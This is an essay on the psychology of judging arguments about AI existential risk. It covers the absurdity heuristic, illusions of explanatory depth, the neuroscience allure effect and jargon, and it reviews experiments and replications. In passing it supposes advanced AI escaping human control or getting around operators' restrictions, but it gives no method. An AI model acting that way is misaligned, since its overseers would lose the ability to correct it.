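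A more rigorous version of the objection relies on the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs the premises of several writers on AI risk, finds this principle in the investor Marc Andreessen's argument, along with an unstated premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. The principle follows from Bayes' theorem if "extraordinary" means improbable on the evidence. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. The principle does not follow if "extraordinary" only means unlike anything the reader has met before, so the unstated premise needs separate support.

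*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to supply it in two ways, the first of which is an appeal to trends. If a theory predicting catastrophe turns out to be wrong, people should return to what the record suggests, and AI has tended to become more useful to humans over time. This does justify a low prior for catastrophe. How far that prior extends depends on whether the trend would continue once systems were more capable than the people overseeing them. The warning essay denies that it would, and the record contains no such systems.

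Second, it appeals to how ideas reach people. Most bad ideas disappear unless a popular story makes them famous, so among the ideas a person has heard of, those from science fiction will be worse on average. Suppose there are 100 good ideas and 900 bad ones, and half of each come from fiction. A person hears all the good ideas and all the bad ones from fiction, but only a tenth of the other bad ones. She then hears 500 ideas from fiction, of which 50 are good, and 95 others, of which 50 are good. An idea she has heard therefore has a 10 percent chance of being good if it comes from fiction and a 53 percent chance if it doesn't.

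The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that the idea survived because of the stories. If researchers would have raised and spread the concern without any films, the films are little evidence of whether it is correct.

People who take the risk seriously differ in how they answer the comparison with fiction. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, locate the danger in deploying a system that pursues its objective more intelligently than the people who specified that objective. They say the machine need not become conscious and malevolent, as media versions suggest. The forum writer skluug instead accepts that people are worried about Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, without the time travel. The answers are compatible, since a machine could be as dangerous as Skynet without hating anyone. A reader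 can test the comparison by asking which features of the film the argument needs. If the argument depended on time travel, that would be a good reason to reject it, but it does not.

### Mocked predictions and long arguments

Another common reply is that people have mocked many predictions that came true. Yudkowsky cites the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares while claiming that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. ControlAI also recommends mentioning "impossible" technologies that became real. Such examples leave out the mocked predictions that failed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quotes Carl Sagan's observation that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

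Suppose that 50 of 1,000 bold predictions come true, and that people mocked 30 of those 50 and 855 of the 950 that failed. A list of the 30 mocked predictions that came true would look impressive. Yet only 3 percent of the mocked predictions came true, compared with 17 percent of the others, so in this example mockery is evidence against a prediction. To find the real figures, someone would have to collect predictions before knowing how they turned out.

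Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call future developments absurd. A standard way to score forecasts multiplies the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened. By this measure, giving every absurd-sounding prediction a 1 percent chance scores worse than giving each one 50 percent only if more than about 15 percent of them come true. Yudkowsky doesn't count how many did, and another commenter doubted that a count would support him. But calling things absurd can be overconfident even when it scores better than saying 50 percent. If 10 percent of the predictions come true, giving each one a 10 percent chance scores better than giving each one 1 percent.

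The best defence of the heuristic is that strange conclusions reached by long arguments are usually wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strange conclusions are true, and that 9 of these have a convincing argument. Suppose also that a fifth of the 990 false ones, or 198, have an argument that looks just as convincing to a reader who can't find the mistake. Then only 9 of the 207 convincing arguments, about 4 percent, lead to a true conclusion. Each extra step is another place where the reader could miss a mistake, so longer arguments for false conclusions are more likely to seem convincing. A specialist who can find the mistakes may reasonably be much more confident in an argument that convinces her.

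This justifies assigning a low probability, but not refusing to look further. Four percent is four times the 1 percent prior, and a 4 percent chance of catastrophe would matter a great deal.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes checkpoints along any path to human extinction by rogue AI, and treats reaching them as a warning that the risk has become more pressing. People who worry about AI can reply that there may be several routes to disaster. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. But if every route has to pass the same unlikely checkpoint, the total chance of disaster can't exceed the chance of passing it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which checkpoints all the routes share.

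### When the idea stops sounding strange

Officials and companies now routinely talk about *superintelligence*, AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. A reader who has heard the word every week for a year may find the first essay less absurd than she once did, although she has learned nothing new about its premises. Neither her new comfort with the idea nor her earlier doubt, if it came only from unfamiliarity, is evidence about whether the idea is true.

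Familiarity can also make people more suspicious of an idea. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that people were more inclined to think a statement had circulated as fake news if they had seen it before. A reader who already regards superintelligence as a marketing term may grow more suspicious with each mention, but repetition is no better a reason for suspicion than for comfort with the idea.

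Statements by officials and executives can be evidence if the speakers know things the public does not. The strength of that evidence depends on whether they would say the same thing if the claim were false. Companies may want to impress investors, and officials may be repeating what companies told them, in which case ten speeches could provide no more information than one.

The events that prompted the talk can be better evidence, but different events support different premises. When AI systems succeed at tasks that sceptics expected to remain out of reach, this supports the first essay's premise that some company will build a system more capable than humans, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system would escape control. A documented case of an AI system getting around its operators' restrictions is more direct evidence for that second premise, and a long run of capable systems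 staying within their restrictions is more direct evidence against it.

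## The illusion of explanatory depth

A reader who has grown used to the idea of superintelligence may also come to feel that she understands how it would work. The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with ordinary objects such as zippers and can openers. Other researchers have since applied their method to political policies and arguments.

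### Rating, explaining and rating again

To show that people overrate their understanding, researchers need a way to test that understanding. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a device can repair it, predict how it will behave, or say what would happen if one of its parts were different.

Rozenblit and Keil asked people to attempt an explanation and then judge themselves again. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their experiment, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated it with some changes. The main steps are these:

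1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, on which 1 means a shallow understanding and 7 an expert's, from worked examples.
2. They rate how well they understand each of 48 items.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, then rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question that requires knowing the mechanism, and give another rating. For a manual air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber.
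5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rate the understanding they had before reading it.
6. They rate the understanding they have now.

Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly across several studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. A lower rating doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was too high, since a participant might know more than she manages to write down, or might guess that the researchers expect her to become humbler. But the size of the drop depends on what people are asked about, which these possibilities alone would not explain.

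### Why devices differ from facts and stories

Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta). According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop was much smaller for facts and stories, and absent for procedures. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise say that adults judge their knowledge of these much more accurately than their knowledge of explanations.

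The illusion of explanatory depth differs from the general overconfidence on which Trout relied. General overconfidence would inflate people's ratings of how well they understand film plots as much as their ratings of how well they understand zippers, but people overrate their understanding of zippers more. Ylikoski notes that other researchers have criticised the evidence for a general bias. Even if the critics are right, Keil's claim still holds, because it concerns a specific error about explanations.

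Ylikoski lists four causes of the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. A person looking at a bicycle can see how the chain joins the pedals to the wheel, and she may mistake what she can see for what she remembers. Devices also have parts within parts, so someone who understands that brakes stop a car may assume she knows what the brake lines and pads do. Explanations have no obvious end point, so it is hard to check in advance whether one's own is complete. Finally, people rarely explain devices, so they have little record of their successes and failures.

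Facts, stories and procedures mostly lack these features. A person who tries to name a capital soon finds out whether a name comes to mind. She has probably retold film plots, which have clear endings, and she has cooked pasta and tasted how it turned out.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected a simpler cause. When someone asks how well you understand a zipper, you may think of what it does, which you know very well. The later steps test whether you know how its parts make it do that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker. She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

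They tested this on 83 students, using a zipper and an air pump. At the start, some students rated their general understanding of the devices, and others rated their understanding of the physical workings. The drop in ratings was about 0.6 standard deviations smaller for those who rated the physical workings, and they report no drop in that group for the air pump. They counted each student's ratings of the two devices as separate observations, which makes the combined result look more precise than it is, but the drop was also significantly smaller for each device alone.

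So part of the illusion comes from an ambiguous question, and the same ambiguity can mislead people outside the laboratory. A reader may know that safety testing is meant to catch dangerous AI systems before release, and mistake this for knowing how a test would catch one. Both essays on AI risk depend on the details of how such safeguards work or fail.

### Defending a position

A person who reads an essay may believe that she could defend its conclusion. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014), Fisher and Keil tested whether people overrate their ability to defend their own positions. They first had 118 adults rate sample arguments, and kept the 95 whose ratings were close to those of earlier raters. These participants could therefore judge other people's arguments about as well as most people.

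These participants then took under two minutes to rate how well they could justify their views on 20 controversial topics. They wrote the best argument they could on four topics, such as capital punishment or global warming, and rated themselves again. Their average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale, a drop of about half a standard deviation. Variations on the task produced similar drops.

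| Task | People | Before writing | After writing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for own position | 95 | 4.40 | 3.72 | 0.68 |
| Same, with the audience specified | 85 | 4.08 | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| List pros and cons | 54 | 3.78 | 2.86 | 0.92 |
| Argue for the opposing position | 68 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 0.72 |
| Argue for own position after writing the opposing case | 53 | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.73 |

Fisher and Keil also asked 27 other people to rate 36 written arguments. The writers rated their own arguments 4.03 on average and the judges rated them 3.31, so people still seemed to overrate their arguments after writing them. The judges came from the same pool of online workers as the writers, so their ratings measure how well the arguments justified a position to the writers' peers, not whether the arguments were sound.

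People who cared more about the topics rated themselves higher, with a correlation of 0.45 before writing and 0.38 afterwards. Fisher and Keil found no significant correlation between how much people cared and how the judges rated their arguments, and concluded that caring does not improve arguments. But the correlation was 0.12, and with only 36 arguments its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so people who care may well write somewhat better arguments.

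When people wrote the opposing case before rating their ability to defend their own, the correlation between how much they cared and that first rating fell from 0.45 to 0.16. Fisher and Keil used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction of the difference. Under the usual two-sided test, it would narrowly miss significance. Writing the opposing case did not remove the illusion, since ratings still fell by as much as before.

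None of these participants had just read an essay on the topic. An essay gives readers reasons they can repeat, so they should be better able to defend its conclusion for a while. But their confidence could rise more than their ability, especially their ability to answer objections the essay did not mention.

### Whether explaining a policy moderates opinions

If strong opinions depend on an inflated sense of understanding, exposing the illusion might moderate them. In 2013, Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman reported that people who explained in detail how a policy works rated their understanding of it lower and came to hold more moderate views on it, according to their abstract, which Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Asking people to list reasons for their preferences did not have these effects. One of the policies was a cap-and-trade system, in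 which firms buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit carbon.

The difference between explaining and giving reasons is central to their claim. To explain cap-and-trade, a person has to say how a limit on permits would change what a power company does, and she may discover that she can't. But she can give a reason for supporting it just by saying that the climate matters.

Fisher and Keil's participants did lower their ratings after giving reasons. Fisher and Keil suggest that this is because they asked about familiar topics such as abortion, which have no straightforward mechanism to explain, while Fernbach and colleagues asked about technical policies. They left this for later research to test.

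In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the 2013 experiments, registering their plans in advance. Two studies, with 306 and 405 participants, compared explaining with giving reasons, and a third, with 343, repeated the other experiment. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their positions were no less extreme and they favoured their own political side as much as before. Giving reasons for an existing belief strengthened it, as earlier research had found.

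FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in the same atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication and adds another by Walker and colleagues (2023). In their larger study, people held more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy. One possible reason is that people asked to explain a policy they support start defending it, which would make the exercise resemble giving reasons.

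Sloman, one of the four original researchers, defended a narrower version of the claim in 2022. In new experiments, explaining reduced people's self-rated understanding and the extremity of their views on issues they judge by consequences, but not on issues that involve *protected values*, which people refuse to trade off against other things. Someone who supports a carbon market because it will cut emissions might become less sure after failing to explain how, while someone who thinks pollution is simply wrong has no reason to become less sure, because her view doesn't depend on how the market works.

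This condition is plausible, but it does not clearly explain the failed replications, since Crawford and Ruscio followed the original experiments closely. Opinions on the same policies may have become matters of principle since 2013. If so, the moderation of opinions depends on the political climate and may not appear in a debate about AI. The drop in self-rated understanding has held up much better than the moderation of opinions.

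It is also not obvious that people should become more moderate when they discover how little they can explain. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that advanced AI will escape human control, and then finds she cannot say how a system would get past its operators. She should become less sure if her confidence came from her own understanding of how this would happen, but if she was relying on the judgment of specialists, she has learned nothing about whether they are right.

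### Knowing what other people know

People depend on others for most of what they use and believe. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008) report in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* that adults have a strong sense of how knowledge is distributed among other people. They use this sense to find information, defer to experts and support their own incomplete understanding.

According to the *community-of-knowledge* account, the illusion arises because people do not clearly separate what they know from what others know. People think they know how something works when in fact somebody else knows and they could find out. Similarly, in the mistake about the bicycle, a person treats information within easy reach as if it were in her head. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the account to search engines and AI, and predicts that the illusion will grow as these make answers easier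 to obtain.

Relying on other people's knowledge is usually sensible. A patient can reasonably trust a vaccine without knowing how it trains the immune system. She would be wrong to think she could explain it, but that mistake may do little harm until she has to judge a dispute about the mechanism. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes people as having only skeletal expectations about how things work and supplementing them by evaluating and relying on what others know.

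Such reliance works if somebody has the knowledge and the person can tell who. Ylikoski points out that even scientists must judge work outside their own field by indirect signs such as reputation, because a person's sense of understanding doesn't tell her what other people understand. Specialists disagree about AI risk, and each essay can cite those who agree with it, so a reader who relies on one essay gets only one side's understanding. She may also assume that somebody knows in detail how a future system would escape control, or why it could not, when nobody does.

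### Explanations from chatbots

A reader who finds an essay hard can ask a chatbot to explain it. To tell whether the answer inflates her sense of understanding, researchers have to measure both how well she thinks she understands and what she can do. Suppose she has to predict how an AI system will behave in ten situations. Before reading an explanation, she expects to get five right and does. Afterwards, she expects to get eight right and gets six. The explanation improved her predictions but also made her overconfident.

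Some experiments measure only people's feeling of understanding. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments in which people read explanations of app-based treatments for insomnia or nicotine dependence. In both, people rated explanations simplified by a language model as easier, clearer and more comprehensible than the other versions. The differences were modest. A randomly chosen reader of the simplified text would rate its comprehensibility higher than a reader of the other version would about 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

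*Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education* found that students who used the chatbot became significantly more confident in applying information, but their scores on exam questions did not significantly improve and in some cases were worse than with conventional methods. Many students praised the chatbot's clarity and directness. An inflated sense of understanding would produce this pattern, but the study was small and could have missed a real improvement in scores.

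Research on whether explanations of AI systems help people understand them is mixed. *Irresponsible Counselors (2026)* describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read explanations of a system's decisions felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior? (2026)* found that a language model's explanations of its own answers made people both more confident and more accurate when they predicted its answers to altered questions. Without explanations, people tended to assume the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, most clearly when the original answer was wrong.

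These results are compatible, since people can get better at predicting a system and still overestimate how well they predict it. The size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Predicting a chatbot's answers is a different skill from understanding the subject it explains, so even a large gain would not show that readers learn much about AI risk from a chatbot's explanations.

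*Ultra Strong Machine Learning (2025)* tested whether explanations help people learn a strategy. Learners did no better with a language model's explanations than by working the strategy out for themselves, even when the explanations were rated highly. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had started out performing better. The results show that a well-structured explanation can be rated highly and teach little, though the comparisons among groups of learners were exploratory. They do not show that the learners felt they understood, because the ratings came from other language models.

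Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that scientists are also at risk of illusions of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* cites them in arguing that scientists who replace their own thinking with a model's output risk illusions they could have avoided. A scientist who works through an analysis herself finds out where it breaks down, as participants in the 2002 experiments did when they tried to write an explanation. If a model does the analysis, she can skip the step where she would have noticed the gap.

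In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) responds to the worry that scientists generally suffer from illusions of understanding because all explanations are incomplete. Heck doubts that this follows. A person who knows that her account leaves things out is not deceived about it. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions before seeing the data, because these expose gaps in an explanation. A reader can similarly check claims about what AI systems will do in the next year by writing down what she expects and later comparing it with what happened.

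## Irrelevant neuroscience and other reductive detail

An explanation can also give a reader a false sense of understanding by mentioning the brain. In the best-known crossed experiments, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and four colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations. Researchers call the resulting rise in ratings the *seductive allure effect*. Later researchers asked whether the effect comes from words or pictures, whether other sciences produce it too, and whether it changes what people believe or only how satisfied they feel.

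### One finding explained four ways

The 2008 experiments used 18 psychological findings. One was the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Participants who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 percent of people knew this when only half did. The table paraphrases the four explanations, which *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints with slight edits.

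| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No neuroscience | People struggle to take someone else's point of view, so they assume others know what they know. | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans trace the effect to a frontal-lobe circuit that plays a part in self-knowledge. People struggle to take someone else's point of view, so they assume others know what they know. | Brain scans trace the effect to a frontal-lobe circuit that plays a part in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

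The good explanation gives a cause, while the circular one only repeats that people misjudge what others know. The sentence about brain scans names a brain region without explaining what happens there or why that would make people overestimate others' knowledge.

In the first of the 2008 experiments, 81 novices rated how satisfying they found the explanations, from −3 to +3. Each person saw both good and circular explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Good explanations averaged 0.88 and circular ones −0.28. Neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying and had almost no effect on ratings of the good ones. Students in a neuroscience class also gave circular explanations higher ratings when they contained neuroscience, but experts did not.

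The wording may have contributed to this result. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, pointed out that the plain circular version said the curse of knowledge happens *because* people make more mistakes about others' knowledge, which is easy to recognise as repetition. The neuroscience version mentioned the frontal lobe after "because" and left the repetition for a separate sentence. Readers may have missed the circularity because of this sentence structure, regardless of their views on neuroscience.

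Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore moved the neuroscience to a separate sentence at the end and tested 91 students on all 18 findings. On a seven-point scale, the students rated good explanations 0.70 points above circular ones, and neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points. The increase was about the same for both kinds of explanation, so neuroscience made students more lenient without measurably weakening their discrimination between the two. On average, they still rated a circular explanation with neuroscience about 0.2 points above a good one without it.

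### Pictures and words

David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that brain images have a similar effect. People read summaries of brain research and rated the scientific reasoning higher when the text came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. One invented study concluded that watching television could improve mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe. The bar chart showed only the lobe's total activity, whereas the scan showed that both tasks activated similar places within it. People may have found the scan more convincing because it gave them more evidence.

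Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people after failing to build on McCabe and Castel's result. They combined their data with the original data and estimated an effect close to zero. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found that brain images did little to raise people's opinion of research.

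These experiments added pictures to text that was already about the brain, so they couldn't show whether adding neuroscience to an explanation without any improves its ratings. The experiment with 91 students tested this. Adding a sentence of neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points, and adding a brain image to that sentence raised them by another 0.05. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did not test an image without the sentence, so an image might have some effect alone. But their result suggests that people respond more to the idea that the brain is involved than to the look of a scan.

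Explanations with neuroscience are also usually longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience by writing long and short explanations of four findings, each with and without neuroscience. They shortened the neuroscience versions as well as padding the plain ones, because padding might itself put readers off. The table gives average satisfaction on the scale from −3 to +3.

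| Comparison | Higher-rated versions | Lower-rated versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or circular | 0.58 (good) | −0.13 (circular) | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 (with) | 0.11 (without) | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 (long) | 0.12 (short) | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised ratings independently and by similar amounts, but both had much less influence than the quality of the explanation. Neuroscience clearly raised ratings for only two of the four findings.

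In another experiment in the same paper, people read a good explanation and a circular one and chose the more satisfying, or said that the two were equal. They picked the good one 63.5 percent of the time when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the circular one did. If neuroscience made people worse at recognising circularity, they should have done worse when both explanations contained it, but if anything they did better. They did worse when only the circular explanation contained it, as the leniency account predicts. This drop came mostly from undergraduates; online workers did not do significantly worse in that condition than when neither explanation contained neuroscience.

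Some participants deliberately used neuroscience as a cue. Weisberg and colleagues asked them to justify their choices. When an explanation included neuroscience, 58 percent of the justifications mentioned the brain, and 84 percent of those counted it in the explanation's favour. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others complained that naming the frontal lobe did not explain anything.

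In a third experiment, a plain reference to "brain scans" raised ratings as much as naming the scanning technique and the brain region. A simple statement that scientists have seen something happen in the brain could therefore still influence readers who are wary of jargon.

### Detail from a more basic science

A *reductive* explanation accounts for something in terms of its smaller parts or more fundamental processes, as when a chemist explains a molecule's behaviour by describing its atoms. Many reductive explanations are good, so people could learn to favour explanations that resemble them even when the lower-level detail explains nothing. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed that this is why irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people. If so, irrelevant chemistry should make biological explanations more appealing, just as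 irrelevant neuroscience does with psychological ones. They called the general effect the *reductive allure effect* in a 2016 journal article.

They ordered six sciences from social science through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. For each science, they chose four findings and wrote good and bad explanations of each, with and without irrelevant detail from the next science down. For physics, the detail concerned smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The four versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words.

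One biological finding was that male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females, also bob more when another male is nearby and no female is present. The good explanation was that the males are territorial and that bobbing is a sign of aggression towards rivals. The bad one was that males are looking for mates and often bob in the mating season. The chemical detail was that aggressive animals tend to have more testosterone.

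The 259 participants gave explanations with reductive detail an average of 1.26 and those without it 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so quality mattered more than five times as much. Their statistical model put the effect of reductive detail at 0.21 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so the true effect could have been almost nothing. The separate results for each science were also mixed:

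- In psychology, neuroscience raised ratings significantly.
- In neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics, reductive detail raised ratings, but the increases fell just short of significance.
- In social science, adding psychology lowered ratings, from 1.13 to 0.90.

The social science result contradicts a general preference for lower-level detail. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people dislike explanations in terms of individual people, and link this to the public's generally low opinion of psychology as a science.

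The lizard example also shows how hard it is to write detail that adds nothing. The bad explanation did not mention aggression, but the added sentence about testosterone did, so a reader could infer that the males were threatening each other. Experts confirmed that the added sentences explained nothing, but someone who rated the bad explanation more highly for this clue would have had some reason to.

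On a rival account, people favour neuroscience because they think of the brain as the engine of the mind. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this by comparing neuroscience with irrelevant detail from other sciences. In explanations of the curse of knowledge, for example, the natural science detail linked self-knowledge to changes in the structure of DNA, and the social science detail linked it to growing up in interdependent societies. In two experiments, with 96 and 108 students, explanations with neuroscience scored 0.33 and 0.36 points higher than those with detail from other natural sciences.

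Prestige cannot easily explain this. The students admired the natural sciences much more than the social sciences, yet natural science detail scored 0.20 points higher than social science detail in one experiment and 0.07 points lower in the other. The natural science sentences also seemed comparable in quality to those about the brain, since other students who judged them in isolation thought they were about as likely to appear in a textbook or academic publication.

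The two accounts can be reconciled if people want detail from the level directly below. Genes are further from the mind than brains are, so DNA may seem too remote to explain a mistake about what other people know. In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues asked 82 people which research methods would help answer questions from five sciences. People generally chose methods from the same science or the next one down. This is a sensible way to look for explanations, and it would mislead people only when the lower-level detail is irrelevant.

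Replications have not supported the general effect. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to the originals. None reproduced the effect. The team suggests that it may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. In an earlier conference abstract, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), the same team found no difference between politicised and apolitical topics, or between conservatives and liberals.

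FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists another failed replication, from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. This replication is weaker evidence, because the experiment may have been unable to detect much. The students also failed to find a significant difference between good and bad explanations, which was a very strong effect in the original study.

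Several teams have found the effect of neuroscience on explanations of psychology using different materials, so it is better supported than a general effect of lower-level detail. The failures give little reason to expect that such detail makes explanations more satisfying in general, though someone might suppose so on hearing a chatbot dismissed with the remark that "it is just matrix multiplication".

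### Satisfaction and conviction

Most of these experiments asked people how good or satisfying they found an explanation. In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) also included research that asked other questions. They pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants, and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect that varied considerably between experiments. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, which agrees with the failed replications of McCabe and Castel, and stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience.

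Neuroscience raised people's satisfaction and their sense of understanding more than it affected how convincing they found a case or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. Bennett and McLaughlin also report that it did not change how well people actually understood the material.

Researchers found the difference between these outcomes by chance, so it needs a test designed for the purpose. The experiments also differed in more than the question participants answered. Mock jurors hear other evidence and have to decide what should happen to a defendant. A brain scan could make the defendant seem less responsible or more dangerous. If it does both, the effects could cancel out even though the scan influenced individual jurors.

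Still, the difference matters for judging arguments such as the two essays on AI risk. They defend disputed forecasts, so ratings of convincingness are the closer comparison, and irrelevant neuroscience affected those ratings less.

A reader could therefore finish an essay full of irrelevant technical detail feeling that she understands the issue much better, even though her estimate of the risk has hardly changed. The feeling might still do harm, because if people stop inquiring when things seem clear, as Nguyen suggests, she may not read the other essay. Experiments that measure satisfaction and belief immediately after reading would not detect this effect.

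If she does read both essays side by side, she may be more exposed to the effect, because it was larger in within-subject experiments.

### A classroom experiment with a different result

Experts in the 2008 experiments rated good explanations lower when they contained neuroscience, whereas novices and students have usually rated explanations with neuroscience higher. Students in a classroom experiment at the University of Göttingen also rated a good explanation lower when it contained neuroscience. Since 2008, Julia Fischer has used the curse of knowledge in a lecture there for second- and third-year biology and biochemistry students. Each student receives a slip of paper with one of the four explanations and rates it from −2 to 2. Väth and colleagues analysed the ratings of 887 students from 2008 to 2022, leaving out two years when the pandemic moved the exercise online.

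| Version | Good explanation | Circular explanation | Average (leniency) | Gap (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neuroscience | 0.83 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| With neuroscience | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Adding neuroscience narrowed the gap between students' ratings of the good and circular explanations by 0.66 points, mainly because the good explanation's rating fell by 0.55. The circular explanation's rating rose by only 0.11, so students were slightly less lenient overall.

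The wording may be one reason. In the plain version, the good explanation says that the curse happens because people have trouble taking another point of view. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduces the frontal lobe, and the real cause becomes a separate statement. This change could hide the cause in a good explanation, just as it could hide the lack of one in a circular explanation. Biology students might also have recognised the sentence about the brain as padding and rated the explanation lower for it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

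Väth and colleagues did not test whether the gap shrank by more than chance, because they fitted no statistical model to the classroom ratings. A rough calculation suggests that it did. If the four groups were equal in size and the ratings were as spread out as the scale permits, the standard error of the change (how far it would typically vary by chance) would be about 0.27 points. The change was 0.66 points, about two and a half times that. Real ratings are less spread out, which would make the standard error smaller. But individual classes varied a lot, and a clear preference for the good explanation without neuroscience emerged only after about 400 students had taken part.

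The main limitation of the classroom experiment is that it used only one finding, the curse of knowledge. Having more students rate it would not show whether neuroscience lowers the ratings of other good explanations. The effect of neuroscience differed across the four findings that Weisberg and colleagues used in 2015, and when Väth and colleagues later tested all 18 findings online, ratings varied between findings about as much as between good and bad explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience has usually raised ratings in other studies, so the drop in Göttingen may be due more to how one sentence fitted into one explanation than to neuroscience in general.

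## Jargon: more satisfying and less comprehensible

*Jargon* is the specialised vocabulary of an expert group, such as physicists or lawyers. Researchers studying explanatory allure have often found that technical terms make an explanation more satisfying, but researchers studying science communication have found that such terms put readers off. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, describe a dilemma for scientists who write for the public, since technical language conveys precision and authority but simpler language is clearer.

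### Readers who are put off

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Some read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read versions with simpler words in their place. On a seven-point scale for ease of processing, people rated the versions with jargon 4.57 on average and the versions without it 5.27, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

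Giving people definitions made no detectable difference, but they had to move the mouse over a term to see its definition, so some may never have looked. The scale also included the item "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and paragraphs full of technical terms were bound to score low on it even with definitions available.

Bullock and colleagues argue that the difficulty also made people resist the message, see more risk in the technologies and support them less, but the evidence for this is weaker. They multiplied the effect of jargon on ease by the association between ease and each of the other answers, and got small indirect effects: 0.21 points more resistance, 0.11 points more perceived risk and 0.08 points less support. They did not report whether people who read jargon supported the technologies less overall. If jargon also made the writer seem more expert, for example, that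 could have offset the loss of support. And since people reported ease, resistance and support in the same survey, those who already disliked the technologies may have found the paragraphs harder for that reason.

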